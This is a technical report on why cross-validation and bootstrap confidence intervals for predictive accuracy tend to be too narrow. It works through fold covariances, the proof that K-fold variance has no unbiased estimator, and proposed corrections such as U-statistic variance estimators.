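# Why cross-validation and bootstrap intervals for model accuracy can be too narrow, and the corrections proposed

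## What an accuracy interval is meant to cover

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on new data. An analyst divides one dataset into parts, fits the model on some of them, scores it on the rest, repeats this with the parts exchanged, and averages the scores. A different dataset would have given a different average, so researchers usually report a range around it, such as "80% accuracy, 95% confidence interval 76% to 84%". The usual formulas for that range are designed for independent measurements, but cross-validation scores all come from the same observations, so the ranges are often too narrow. The bootstrap, which resamples the data instead of dividing it, has the same problem.

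A loss function measures how bad a single prediction is. The common choice for a numerical outcome is squared error. For a yes-or-no outcome it is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The average zero-one loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate, so an interval for either converts directly into an interval for the other. A model's risk is its average loss over an unlimited supply of new observations from the same population. Nobody can observe the risk, and the average loss on the training data underestimates it because the model was fitted to those observations.

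Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) note in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that a dedicated test set gives an unbiased estimate of the model's risk and a reliable interval by textbook methods. They add that practitioners rarely want to keep valuable data out of the final model. Resampling lets practitioners estimate the risk without holding data out of that model.

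### Ways of reusing one dataset

In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly splits the n observations into K groups of equal size, called folds. A model trains on K − 1 of the folds and predicts the observations in the remaining one. The analyst repeats this for each fold, so every observation gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it. The cross-validation estimate is the average loss over these n predictions. This report's running example uses n = 500 and K = 10, so each fold holds 50 observations and each of the ten models trains on 450. The analyst usually discards these ten models and keeps an eleventh, trained on all 500 observations.

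Repeated K-fold cross-validation runs the whole procedure R times, reshuffling the data each time, and averages the results. This requires RK model fits, but it makes the result depend less on any one shuffle.

Monte Carlo cross-validation, also called subsampling, uses random splits instead of folds. The analyst independently splits the data S times into a training part of size n_train and a test part of size n_test, then averages the S test scores. Some observations may be tested several times and others never. With ten splits that each set aside 10% of the data, an observation has about a 35% chance of never entering a test part.

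The bootstrap draws n observations from the dataset with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The model trains on this sample and is tested on the observations left out, called the out-of-bag observations. With 500 observations, a bootstrap sample contains about 316 distinct ones and leaves out about 184. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, give the limiting share of distinct observations as 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They treat all these schemes as one procedure that varies only in how it generates the splits.

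### What the estimate is an estimate of

Suppose the running example yields 80% accuracy. That figure could describe at least three things.

The first is the risk of the fitted model, which is the average loss on new data for the specific model trained on the available data. A hospital about to install a diagnostic model wants this number because it will use that model. The risk depends on the training data, so a second sample of 500 patients would produce a different model with a different risk.

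Expected risk is the average of that quantity over all training sets of the same size from the same population. It describes a training procedure rather than a model. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, associate it with the researcher who proposes a new algorithm. Demonstrating the algorithm on one dataset implies that it will do well on others too, and the particular model fitted is of no further interest. They also observe that the two questions are often conflated. A paper may state that "Logistic regression performs well on this problem", which is a claim about the procedure, but support it with the test score of one fitted model.

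The third candidate is the fold-average test error, the average true error of the K models fitted during one run of cross-validation. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, construct intervals for this target and call it a standard one. Its value depends on both the dataset and how the data are shuffled into folds. Mainly theorists use it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, say it earned recognition "because of its technical properties", meaning that it is the easiest of the three to prove theorems about. An analyst who discards the K models has little use for their average error, except as a stand-in for one of the other two targets.

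In an invented example, the final model is 81% accurate on an unlimited supply of new cases, models trained on samples of 500 average 80.5%, and the ten fold models average 79.8%. In ordinary practice, too, an interval can contain one of these three accuracies and miss another. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) links them in a chain. The cross-validation estimate differs from the fold-average test error because each fold supplies only a finite number of test cases. The fold-average test error differs from the expected risk at the smaller training size, 450 here, because the training sets are random samples. The expected risk at 450 differs from the expected risk at 500 because of the change in training size, and the expected risk at 500 differs from the final model's risk because the full dataset is also a random sample.

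The choice between the risk of the fitted model and expected risk matters more for some learning methods than for others. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the gap between them is negligible for intervals when a method's risk converges faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, as it does for many simple models. For flexible methods such as random forests with many input variables, the gap can be substantial. Resampling also doesn't automatically estimate the target a user has in mind. Bates and colleagues proved that in ordinary linear regression, cross-validation tracks expected risk better than it tracks the risk of the fitted model.

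### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repetitions of the whole study, each with newly drawn data. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) describes its standard error this way, as the variation that would appear across repeated, parallel versions of the survey behind the data.

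A cross-validated accuracy estimate varies with which observations entered the dataset (sampling variance) and how the analyst happened to divide them (split noise). Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles averages out the split noise but does not reduce the sampling variance, so a hundred repetitions on the same 500 observations can agree closely even if a new 500 would give a different result. For this reason, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn against treating the spread of fold scores as an uncertainty interval from independent samples.

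A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Coverage is the percentage of intervals that would contain their target if the same method were applied to many datasets from the same population. If only 800 of 1,000 such intervals contain their target, coverage is 80%, even though each is nominally a 95% interval. Coverage is a property of the method, since any single interval either contains its target or does not.

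Coverage is also defined only for a specified target. Expected risk is the same number for all 1,000 intervals, but the risk of the fitted model and the fold-average test error vary by dataset, so each interval should contain the value for its own dataset. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues broaden the textbook definition to allow for targets that vary in this way, and use the term "coverage intervals".

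### The two naive recipes

The standard error of the mean of m independent measurements is their standard deviation divided by √m. Analysts apply this rule to cross-validation in two ways.

One recipe starts from the K fold scores. With fold accuracies a₁, …, a_K and mean ā, it gives

SE_fold = √[ Σ(a_k − ā)² / (K − 1) ] / √K.

Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, describes the square of this expression as one version of what many people use for the variance. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, says that practitioners report the recipe with a multiplier of 1.96 by default.

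The other recipe pools all n held-out losses e₁, …, e_n, with mean ē, and ignores which fold each came from:

SE_pooled = √[ Σ(e_i − ē)² / (n − 1) ] / √n.

Bates and colleagues use this version as their baseline and name the result the naive cross-validation interval.

In the running example, 400 of the 500 held-out predictions are correct, a proportion of 0.8. The standard deviation of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 depends only on the proportion of 1s, and here it is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Dividing this by √500 gives a pooled standard error of 0.0179, so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.0179, or about 76.5% to 83.5%.

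The fold recipe uses the ten separate scores. Suppose they are 74, 86, 80, 78, 88, 72, 82, 76, 84 and 80%. Their mean is 80% and their standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 1.63 percentage points and an interval from 76.8% to 83.2%. Some analysts replace 1.96 with 2.26, the value from the t-distribution for ten measurements, and get 76.3% to 83.7%. The fold recipe agrees closely with the other recipe here, and on average the two would agree almost exactly if the 500 losses were independent. The fold recipe's result varies more, because it estimates a standard deviation from only ten numbers. Even with independent losses, its standard error would vary from dataset to dataset by roughly a quarter of its value.

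Neither calculation accounts for the fact that the ten models share most of their training data, or that every observation tested in one round helped train the models in the other nine.

### Wrong centre and wrong width

An interval can miss its target because it is in the wrong place or because it is too narrow. These problems need different corrections, and widening an interval is a poor way to correct its location.

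Misplacement has two common causes, which work in opposite directions. The first is training size. Cross-validation scores models trained on fewer observations than the final one, and less data usually means more error, so the estimate tends to be pessimistic. In the running example, each model trains on 450 of the 500 observations. With two folds, each would train on 250, and Baygin and colleagues use this case to illustrate pessimistic bias.

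The shortfall biases the accuracy estimate, which matters when the bias is large relative to the standard error. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, Bates and colleagues find that the bias is of order 1/n. The standard error shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible as n grows. But if the number of input variables grows in proportion to the number of observations and the number of folds stays fixed, the bias approaches a nonzero constant. More data then worsen coverage, because the interval keeps narrowing around a biased estimate. Using more folds as the dataset grows reduces the problem.

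The second cause is selection, which occurs when an analyst tries several models, or several settings of one model, and reports the best score. That score partly reflects luck, so it is optimistic. Ten equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors with a standard error of 0.0179, would produce a best score of about 82.8% on average. Models tested on the same observations have correlated errors, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

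Roth measured how much selecting the best result inflates reported performance, running a clean and a contaminated analysis on identical folds of 2,047 two-class datasets. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average. Reporting the best of several random seeds raised it by 0.045, although the seed changes nothing of substance about the model. The seed effect had disappeared by 5,000 observations, as one would expect of luck. Both increases are larger than the 0.035 that the interval in the running example extends to either side, although AUC and accuracy are different scales.

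An interval can cover its target too rarely because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong. If the centre is exactly right but the true standard error is 1.5 times the naive one, a nominal 95% interval covers the target about 81% of the time. If the width is right but the centre is off by one standard error, coverage is similar, at about 83%. We can tell the two faults apart by the direction of the misses, because an off-centre interval misses mostly on one side, while a narrow one misses on both.

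Bates and colleagues ran this check on simulated linear regressions in which the number of variables grew with the number of observations. Because they had generated the data, they could remove the bias exactly by shifting every interval to the correct centre. A sound 90% interval should then miss 5% of the time on each side. The naive intervals missed more often than that on both sides, which indicates that the standard error was too small.

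## Exact theory of the correlation between folds and splits

The standard error in those regressions was too small because held-out losses are correlated. The variance of an average of n quantities is the sum of their n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². If the quantities are independent, every covariance is zero. The running example has 500 variances and 249,500 covariances, so individually small covariances can make up a large share of the total.

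### Covariance within and between folds

In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet reduced this sum to three terms. They assumed that the observations are independent draws from one population and that the learning algorithm ignores the order of its training data. By symmetry, every held-out loss then has the same variance, σ². Any two losses from the same fold have covariance ω, and any two from different folds have covariance γ.

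The rest is counting. Let m = n/K be the number of observations in a fold. Each loss has m − 1 partners in its own fold and n − m in the other folds. The sum over all n losses is therefore nσ² + n(m − 1)ω + n(n − m)γ, and dividing by n² gives

Var = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

With 500 observations in ten folds, the formula multiplies σ² by 0.002, ω by 0.098 and γ by 0.9. At 80% accuracy σ² is 0.16, so the σ² term is 0.00032, the square of the pooled standard error of 0.0179. If ω is zero and γ is 0.00036, which means a correlation of about 0.002 between losses in different folds, then the γ term is about as large as the σ² term, and the true standard error is 0.025 instead of 0.018.

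The within-fold covariance ω arises because all the losses in a fold come from the same model. If a training set produces a poor model, all 50 losses in that fold tend to be high. ω equals the variance of a model's true error across training sets, so it is never negative. If the target is expected risk, ω matters even with separate test data. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten independent training sets, each with its own independent test set, and fitted linear regressions with 30 input variables. The naive variance estimate was still far too low because it treated losses from the same model as independent.

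The between-fold covariance γ has two causes. First, the training sets overlap. Any two of the ten models in the running example share 400 of their 450 training observations, so they tend to be good or bad together. Second, each observation tested in one fold helps train the models that are scored on the other folds. This produces covariance even without overlap. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that γ is not zero in two-fold cross-validation, where the two training sets share no observations but each is the test set for the model trained on the other. With several shuffles of the data, test sets also overlap, which *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) lists as a further source of covariance between scores.

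On average, the square of the pooled standard error falls short of the true variance by the mean covariance over all pairs of held-out losses, and the square of the fold-based standard error falls short by exactly γ. The fold-based estimate includes ω because a poor model raises the losses of one whole fold, which increases the spread of the fold scores. It misses γ because a disturbance common to all folds moves every score together and does not change their spread. This difficulty also underlies Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem that no estimator of the true variance is unbiased for every population.

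Bengio and Grandvalet measured how much σ² and these covariances each contribute to the variance in ten-fold cross-validation of the same kind of regression. γ contributed heavily in small samples, but in large samples σ² accounted for most of the variance because all the training sets produced nearly the same model. When they repeated the experiment with outliers, drawing 5% of the observations from a distribution with 100 times the variance, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 observations per fitted parameter. Ignoring the covariances in such a case produces an error about as large as the variance.

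### The two roles of an observation

The three-term formula describes the dependence but does not trace it to individual observations. O'Connell and Speiser do, starting from the fact that every observation affects a cross-validation estimate both as a test case and through the models it helps train.

In the running example, each patient, when used as a test case, has an average loss over all the models that other patients' data might have produced. A patient with misleading symptoms has a high average because the loss is high whichever model makes the prediction. O'Connell and Speiser call this average the validation influence, and σ_V² is its variance across patients.

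As a training case, the same patient shifts the expected risk of any model trained on a sample that includes them, slightly raising it if their record is mislabelled and slightly lowering it if the record is informative. The shift is roughly proportional to 1/n_train, so O'Connell and Speiser multiply it by n_train and call the result the training influence, which has variance σ_T². Because both influences belong to the same patient, they may be correlated, and γ₀ is their covariance. It is a different quantity from Bengio and Grandvalet's γ.

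In K-fold cross-validation every observation is a test case once and a training case K − 1 times. Each therefore carries a share 1/n of all the testing and 1/n of all the training. Writing V_i and T_i for the validation and training influences of observation i,

estimate ≈ expected risk + (1/n) Σ [(V_i − expected risk) + T_i].

The correlated losses have become a sum of independent terms, one per observation, and the variance follows at once:

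Var ≈ (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n.

This formula is the first-order part of an identity that holds exactly at every sample size, for any scheme whose training sets all have the same size. The full identity adds terms for the joint effects of pairs of observations, triples, and so on. Each of these terms is zero or positive, so the first-order formula can understate the variance but never overstate it. For many models the joint effects shrink faster than 1/n and matter little in large samples.

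In large samples, the variance of a single held-out loss is usually close to σ_V², so the pooled naive recipe estimates σ_V²/n. It leaves out (σ_T² + 2γ₀)/n, the part due to refitting the model on different data. That part should be included if the target is expected risk. If the target is the fold-average test error, σ_V²/n is the right variance in large samples, because that target changes with the fitted models.

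### When the missing part is zero or negative

The missing part vanishes at first order if the analyst scores the model by the same smooth loss that training minimises. A single training observation moves the fitted model a little, but the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so the movement barely changes the loss. Training influences therefore tend to zero, and so do σ_T² and γ₀. The standard case is logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss, which is the loss that maximum likelihood minimises.

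Scoring the same regression by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, breaks the match unless the limiting model also minimises that score. The argument also requires a smooth loss, so it does not apply to AUC or zero-one loss, and therefore not to intervals for accuracy. Where it does apply, it covers only large samples. Bengio and Grandvalet scored least-squares regression by squared error, a perfect match, and still found a large γ contribution in small samples.

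The missing part can also be negative, which makes the naive interval too wide. This happens when γ₀ is negative and 2|γ₀| is larger than σ_T². A negative γ₀ means that observations with high losses as test cases tend to improve the models trained on them.

Both signs occur in O'Connell and Speiser's main simulation. They used a kernel smoother with two input variables and a fixed bandwidth. A kernel smoother predicts an outcome as a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby training points. The table gives their large-sample constants.

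| Loss | σ_V² | Full first-order constant, σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ₀ | Naive standard error relative to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, numerical outcome | 7.81 | 5.11 | 24% too large |
| Brier score, yes-or-no outcome | 0.0137 | 0.0248 | 26% too small |

For the Brier score, σ_V² omits 45% of the variance, so a nominal 95% interval based on σ_V² alone would cover expected risk about 85% of the time.

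The opposite signs probably reflect the errors this smoother makes. Averaging over neighbours flattens peaks, so numerical outcomes near a peak have large test errors, but training on them improves the curve by pulling it up towards the peak. With a yes-or-no outcome, averaging draws predicted probabilities towards the middle. The largest losses come from surprising outcomes, such as a "no" where "yes" is likely, and training on those draws the probabilities further in the wrong direction.

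### Predicted and measured variances

O'Connell and Speiser computed every constant from its definition instead of fitting it to the results, so their simulations are a real test of the identity. They measured the variance of each estimate over 100,000 simulated datasets of 250, 500 or 1,000 observations. The estimates came from K-fold with two, five and ten folds, leave-one-out (K-fold with one observation per fold), and ten random splits that trained on 50% or 90% of the data.

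When the formula included pairwise joint effects, the measured variance was 0.992 to 1.060 times the predicted variance in all 51 combinations of loss, scheme and sample size. The first-order formula was off by up to 23%, though the largest errors came from two-fold cross-validation on small samples. With ten folds and 500 observations, its prediction was about 2% too low for squared error and the Brier score and 6% too low for AUC.

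A separate check used one-nearest-neighbour regression, for which joint effects do not fade as the sample grows. The model predicts the outcome of the closest training observation, so each squared error depends strongly on one particular pair of observations. In five-fold cross-validation with one input variable, pairwise noise terms supplied 40.5% of the variance at both 250 and 4,000 observations. An interval that used the exact variance covered expected risk 95% of the time. Leaving out the pairwise part reduced coverage to 87% at every sample size, so more data does not fix an interval for such a model if its standard error counts only single-observation effects.

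### Sampling variance, split noise and repetition

The formulas so far describe one run of cross-validation. Given the dataset, the estimates from R shuffled runs are independent draws from one distribution, so averaging them divides their spread in the usual way:

Var = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R.

O'Connell and Speiser prove that this equation is exact. The sampling variance is not divided by R, and it is the same for every scheme with the same training size. Bengio and Grandvalet had already noted that making more K-fold splits of one dataset does not give independent copies of the held-out losses from which to estimate the variance.

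Repeating K-fold cross-validation with new shuffles usually reduces its variance only slightly. Every shuffle gives each observation the same share of testing and training, so the first-order formula contains no split noise. The remaining split noise comes from which observations happen to share a fold. In the kernel-smoother simulation with 500 observations, ten folds and squared error, split noise was 0.3% of the total variance, so endless repetition would have narrowed a correct interval by less than 0.2%. With two folds and 250 observations, split noise was 12% of the total variance. Repetition is more useful for unstable models. In a test of nearest-neighbour regression on 25 observations, split noise was still 2.8% of the sampling variance after six repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, which implies about 17% for a single run.

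Random splits behave differently, because chance determines how often each observation is tested. Suppose the analyst in the running example makes 100 random 90/10 splits of the 500 observations, so that each score is an average over 50 test cases. If those were new cases, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.4/√50, or 0.057. Drawing them without replacement from the same 500 multiplies this by √0.9, giving 0.054. Dividing by √100 gives a naive standard error of 0.0054, so the analyst reports an interval from 78.9% to 81.1%.

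Ten times as many splits would shrink the interval to 79.7–80.3%, even though the analyst has no new data. The table shows the results if the training terms σ_T² and γ₀ are zero, a favourable assumption for accuracy. Standard errors are in percentage points, and coverage refers to the expected risk of models trained on 450 observations.

| Random splits | Naive standard error | Nominal 95% interval | Actual standard error | Approximate coverage |
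|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 | 76.7% to 83.3% | 2.47 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 78.9% to 81.1% | 1.87 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 79.7% to 80.3% | 1.80 | 15% |

As the number of splits grows, the actual standard error approaches 1.79 points, while the naive one approaches zero. Applying the fold recipe to the 100 fold scores from ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation gives nearly the same misleading result as using 100 random splits. Corrected tests for repeated splits add a term that does not shrink with more splits.

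The table also shows that using observations unevenly increases the standard error. The actual standard error is 2.47 points for ten random splits and 1.79 for one run of ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the same number of models on training sets of the same size. In the kernel-smoother simulation with 500 observations, ten random 90/10 splits had about 2.4 times the variance of ten-fold cross-validation for squared error and 1.5 times for the Brier score. Arlot and Lerasle had already found the same ordering for density estimation in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation* (2012), and they too attributed it to the balanced use of observations.

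### Uneven use in bootstrap resamples

Bootstrap resamples share this imbalance and add another. Each resample leaves out a random 37% or so of the observations. With ten resamples of the running dataset, an average observation is out-of-bag 3.7 times, but about five of the 500 are never out-of-bag, so they never count as test cases, and about 17 are out-of-bag seven times or more. Training is also uneven, because a resample may contain several copies of one observation and only one of another.

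O'Connell and Speiser give the extra variance from S resamples, at first order, as

(1.72σ_V² + σ_T² − 2γ₀)/(nS).

For S random 90/10 splits, the corresponding expression is (9σ_V² + 0.11σ_T² − 2γ₀)/(nS). If the training terms are zero, ten bootstrap resamples raise the variance by 17% and ten 90/10 splits by 90%. The bootstrap adds less variance because each resample tests on about 184 observations instead of 50, but its models are trained on only about 316 distinct observations, which makes the accuracy estimate more pessimistic.

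Using many resamples removes the extra variance but leaves the sampling variance unchanged, as with random splits. In the running example, the out-of-bag accuracies of single resamples would have a standard deviation of about 0.023 around their mean. Dividing this by √1,000 gives a "standard error" of 0.0007, which is about 25 times too small.

The bootstrap result is less secure than the K-fold result. It is an approximation, it requires models to respond in a regular way to duplicated observations, and it describes variation around the bootstrap estimate's own average. It also does not cover estimators that combine out-of-bag error with training error, because these estimators test models on observations used to train them.

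### Do more folds increase the variance?

Using more folds does not, at first order, make the average of the fold scores more variable, contrary to a common argument against many folds. The training sets do overlap more, which makes the fold scores more correlated, but the number of folds also affects other terms in the variance of that average.

O'Connell and Speiser's constants can be translated back into Bengio and Grandvalet's covariances. Two losses in the same fold have covariance ω ≈ σ_T²/n_train. For two losses in different folds, the covariance γ is approximately σ_T² times the number of shared training observations divided by n_train², plus 2γ₀/n_train. For 500 observations this gives:

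| Folds | Training size | Shared by two training sets | ω | γ | Covariance part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0 | σ_T²/250 | 2γ₀/250 | (σ_T² + 2γ₀)/500 |
| 5 | 400 | 300 | σ_T²/400 | (0.75σ_T² + 2γ₀)/400 | (σ_T² + 2γ₀)/500 |
| 10 | 450 | 400 | σ_T²/450 | (0.89σ_T² + 2γ₀)/450 | (σ_T² + 2γ₀)/500 |

With more folds, the training sets overlap more, but each observation has less influence because the training sets are larger, and fewer pairs of losses come from the same model. These changes cancel because each observation's share of the training is 1/n regardless of the number of folds. The cancellation requires each fit to depend only on its own training set. It fails, for example, if the analyst chooses a regression penalty proportional to the full sample size and applies it to the smaller training sets.

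Beyond first order, more folds usually reduce the variance. Larger training sets usually make the estimate less sensitive to the sample. Leave-one-out also has no split noise, since the data can be divided into single observations in only one way. In the kernel-smoother simulation with 250 observations, the variance for squared error fell from 0.0243 with two folds to 0.0214 with five, 0.0211 with ten and 0.0210 with leave-one-out. For the Brier score, leave-one-out had 16% less variance than two-fold. At 1,000 observations, the reduction from two-fold to leave-one-out was about 4% for both losses.

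O'Connell and Speiser therefore favour a single run with as many folds as possible over repeated runs with fewer folds when the total number of model fits is fixed. Their proof assumes that the sampling variance does not rise with training size and that the pairwise effects satisfy a sign condition. They give examples in which each condition fails. In one, the outcome's true probability lies between 5/12 and 1/2, and the model predicts the midpoint between the training average and 0.75. The model's sampling variance then rises slightly with more training data.

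AUC needs separate treatment because it compares positive cases with negative ones. Ordinary K-fold compares only cases in the same fold, so using more folds leaves fewer comparisons. In the simulations, five folds gave slightly lower variance than ten at every sample size.

The overlap argument is right about some unstable rules. The majority rule ignores the input variables and predicts whichever label is more common in its training set. If the labels are fair coin flips, its true error is always 50%, so σ_T² and γ₀ are both zero and, under the first-order theory, the naive formula omits nothing. The folds are still correlated. When the rest of the data are nearly balanced, a fold with many 1s pushes the models tested on the other folds towards predicting 1. Two folds therefore make each other's predictions more accurate if the same label is more common in both, and less accurate otherwise.

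*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) derives the covariance between two folds for the majority rule. For 500 observations, its formula implies a standard error of about 0.029 with two folds, 0.035 with ten and 0.097 with leave-one-out, while the naive formula gives 0.022 in all three cases. The leave-one-out standard error is so large because of exact ties. If 250 labels are 1 and 250 are 0, which has a probability of about 3.6%, removing any observation leaves its label in the minority, so all 500 held-out predictions are wrong and the estimated error is 100%. All of this variance comes from joint effects, which O'Connell and Speiser's first-order result assumes are small. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) contrasts the majority rule with stable algorithms, for which adding a fold to the training set should hardly affect the decision and the covariance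 is close to zero.

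## Proof that K-fold variance has no unbiased estimator

Both naive recipes leave out the between-fold covariance γ. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that γ cannot be estimated from the held-out losses and added back without bias. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated datasets equals the quantity it estimates. Their theorem covers estimators calculated only from the n held-out losses of one run of K-fold cross-validation, with any number of folds from two to n. Every such estimator of the variance of the cross-validation estimate is biased for at least one population the data might come from.

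The condition "under every population" is necessary because an analyst who knew the population completely would also know the variance and could report it without bias.

### The proof

The first step narrows the candidates. A smooth function of the losses e₁, …, e_n can be expanded as a power series: a constant, terms in single losses, terms in products of two losses, and so on. On average, single losses contribute multiples of the mean loss μ, and products of three or more contribute higher moments. The true variance depends only on σ², ω and γ, which are all averages of products of two losses with μ² subtracted. Because the match must hold for every population, only the products of two losses can help:

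estimate = Σ_i Σ_j W_ij e_i e_j.

The average of e_i e_j is the covariance of the two losses plus μ². Let a be the total weight on squared losses, b the total weight on pairs from the same fold, and c the total weight on pairs from different folds. The estimator's average is then

a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

By the three-term formula, matching the true variance for all values of σ², ω and γ requires a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n, where m is the number of observations in a fold. The μ² term drops out only if a + b + c = 0, but these weights add up to 1. No choice of weights therefore satisfies all four equations, which completes the proof.

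The weights that satisfy the first three equations are those of ē², the square of the cross-validation estimate. The average of ē² is the variance plus μ². In the running example, ē² is 0.2², or 0.04, while the naive estimate of the variance is only 0.00032. To remove the extra term, the analyst would have to subtract an unbiased estimate of μ². The product of two independent, unbiased estimates of μ would work, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. But one run of cross-validation contains no two independent losses, because the fitted models link every pair.

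Leave-one-out has no pairs within a fold, so b disappears, but the remaining weights, 1/n and (n − 1)/n, still add up to 1. The proof also covers the difference in loss between two algorithms run on the same folds. The proof fails if every round has its own independent training and test sets, because γ is then known to be zero and c can be set to whatever value cancels μ². Bengio and Grandvalet constructed an unbiased estimator this way for their simulation with ten independent pairs of training and test sets.

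### One measurement of the overall average

Bengio and Grandvalet also explained the result by splitting the n losses into uncorrelated components. In the running example, 490 components describe differences between losses in the same fold, nine describe differences between fold averages, and one is the overall average. On a common scale their variances are:

| Component | Number | Variance |
|---|---|---|
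| Differences within folds | n − K | σ² − ω |
| Differences between fold averages | K − 1 | σ² + (m − 1)ω − mγ |
| Overall average | 1 | σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ |

The variance of the cross-validation estimate is the third entry divided by n. The data contain only one measurement of that component, so there is no spread from which to estimate its variance. The fold recipe uses the second entry in place of the third, which causes its shortfall of γ. Assuming normally distributed losses does not help, because the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is then undefined.

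Symmetry alone limits γ only loosely. In the running example, with ω at zero and σ² at 0.16, γ can range from −0.00036 to 0.0032. The true standard error could therefore be anywhere from zero to 5.7 percentage points, compared with the naive value of 1.8. For this reason, Bengio and Grandvalet could not offer even an estimator whose bias is guaranteed to be small.

### How large the covariances were in simulations

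The theorem proves that some bias exists but not how large it is. In Bengio and Grandvalet's regression simulations, training sizes ran from 60 to 600, and the 30 inputs explained about three quarters of the outcome's variance. With clean data, γ shrank as the sample grew, but with outliers it still contributed about as much as σ² to the K-fold variance at the largest training sizes.

A direct calculation for leave-one-out indicates how much γ contributes to the variance on the clean data. If all observations influence the fit about equally, γ's share is roughly the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of observations, which is about 30% with 100 observations and 5% with 600. The within-fold covariance ω contributes little, about a twentieth as much as σ² with ten folds and 100 observations.

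Bengio and Grandvalet rescaled the data with outliers so that the overall signal and noise had the same variance as in the clean data, but the outlying 5% of observations accounted for about 84% of the variation in the inputs. A sample of 120 has about six such observations, and they strongly influence a regression with 30 coefficients, so the fitted model depends on which of them are in the training set.

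They also varied the number of folds from two to 120, with the sample fixed at 120 observations. The total variance and its three parts changed smoothly, with or without outliers, so no particular number of folds removes the problem. These results all come from least-squares regression scored by squared error. They show that the part the naive formula omits can be as large as the part it includes, but not how large it is for a classifier's accuracy.

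### Approximations for a known model

The theorem does not rule out estimators that are biased or that work only for certain models. Upward-biased estimators are easy to find, though some, such as ē², are useless. Consistent estimators, whose relative error vanishes as the sample grows, also exist under stability conditions.

Markatou, Tian and colleagues (2005), in *Analysis of Variance of Cross-Validation Estimators of the Generalization Error*, instead restricted the model by assuming a known learning algorithm and a smooth loss. They expanded the loss around the value it would take if the model had learned the true mean. The variances and covariances of the fold scores then depend on a few properties of the data, such as its variance, and on how many observations the training and test sets share. The analyst estimates the data's properties from the sample and can calculate the overlap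 exactly.

Their simplest case is a model that predicts every new value by the training average. For normally distributed data with variance v, squared error and K folds, the approximate variance of the cross-validation estimate is

(v²/n)[2 + 3K/(n(K − 1))].

The analyst replaces v with the sample variance. This is consistent with the theorem because the formula uses information about the model and the data that the held-out losses don't contain.

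Markatou and colleagues compared their estimator with Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 general-purpose correction for random splits. They simulated 100 normal observations and 15 random splits with test sets of 10 to 50, where they could calculate the true variance. Their estimator's bias was below 3% of the true variance throughout, while the general correction was off by up to 11%. For ten-fold cross-validation, the general correction gave a variance estimate about twice theirs, but Nadeau and Bengio had not designed it for K-fold.

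This was an easy test because the covariance term, the second in the formula above, adds less than 2% to the variance when n = 100 and K = 10. The method also requires data with a finite fourth moment, and Markatou and colleagues warn against using it on highly variable data such as insurance losses.

Zero-one loss is not smooth, so the method does not apply directly to accuracy. Markatou and colleagues replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep cubic curve and tested this on one classifier with a single input variable and a cut-off at the training average. With 200 observations, they obtained a variance of 0.00084, compared with 0.00092 from the general correction, but they did not report the true value. They describe the experiment as very limited. A random forest and a neural network would each require a new derivation.

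### Unbiased estimators for small training sets

The missing ingredient in the proof was an unbiased estimate of μ². Two independent estimates of μ become available if the dataset is large enough to hold two separate groups, each with its own training set and test case. With g training observations, each group needs g + 1, so the dataset must satisfy

n ≥ 2g + 2.

Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*, proved that under this condition there is an unbiased estimator for the variance of the average error over every possible split with g training observations. The result does not apply to K-fold. The average over all splits is a U-statistic, meaning an average of one function over all subsets of a given size, and it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator of expected risk at training size g.

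Wang and Lindsay (2014), in *Variance Estimation of a General U-Statistic with Application to Cross-Validation*, reached the same condition independently of any particular learning method. They require the subset size, here g + 1, to be at most n/2. Wang, in *Extrapolation Techniques in U-statistic Variance Estimation*, gives their estimator in a short form:

variance estimate = (average over all subsets)² − (average product over pairs of subsets with no observation in common).

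The first term plays the role of ē², and the second is the unbiased estimate of μ² that K-fold cannot supply.

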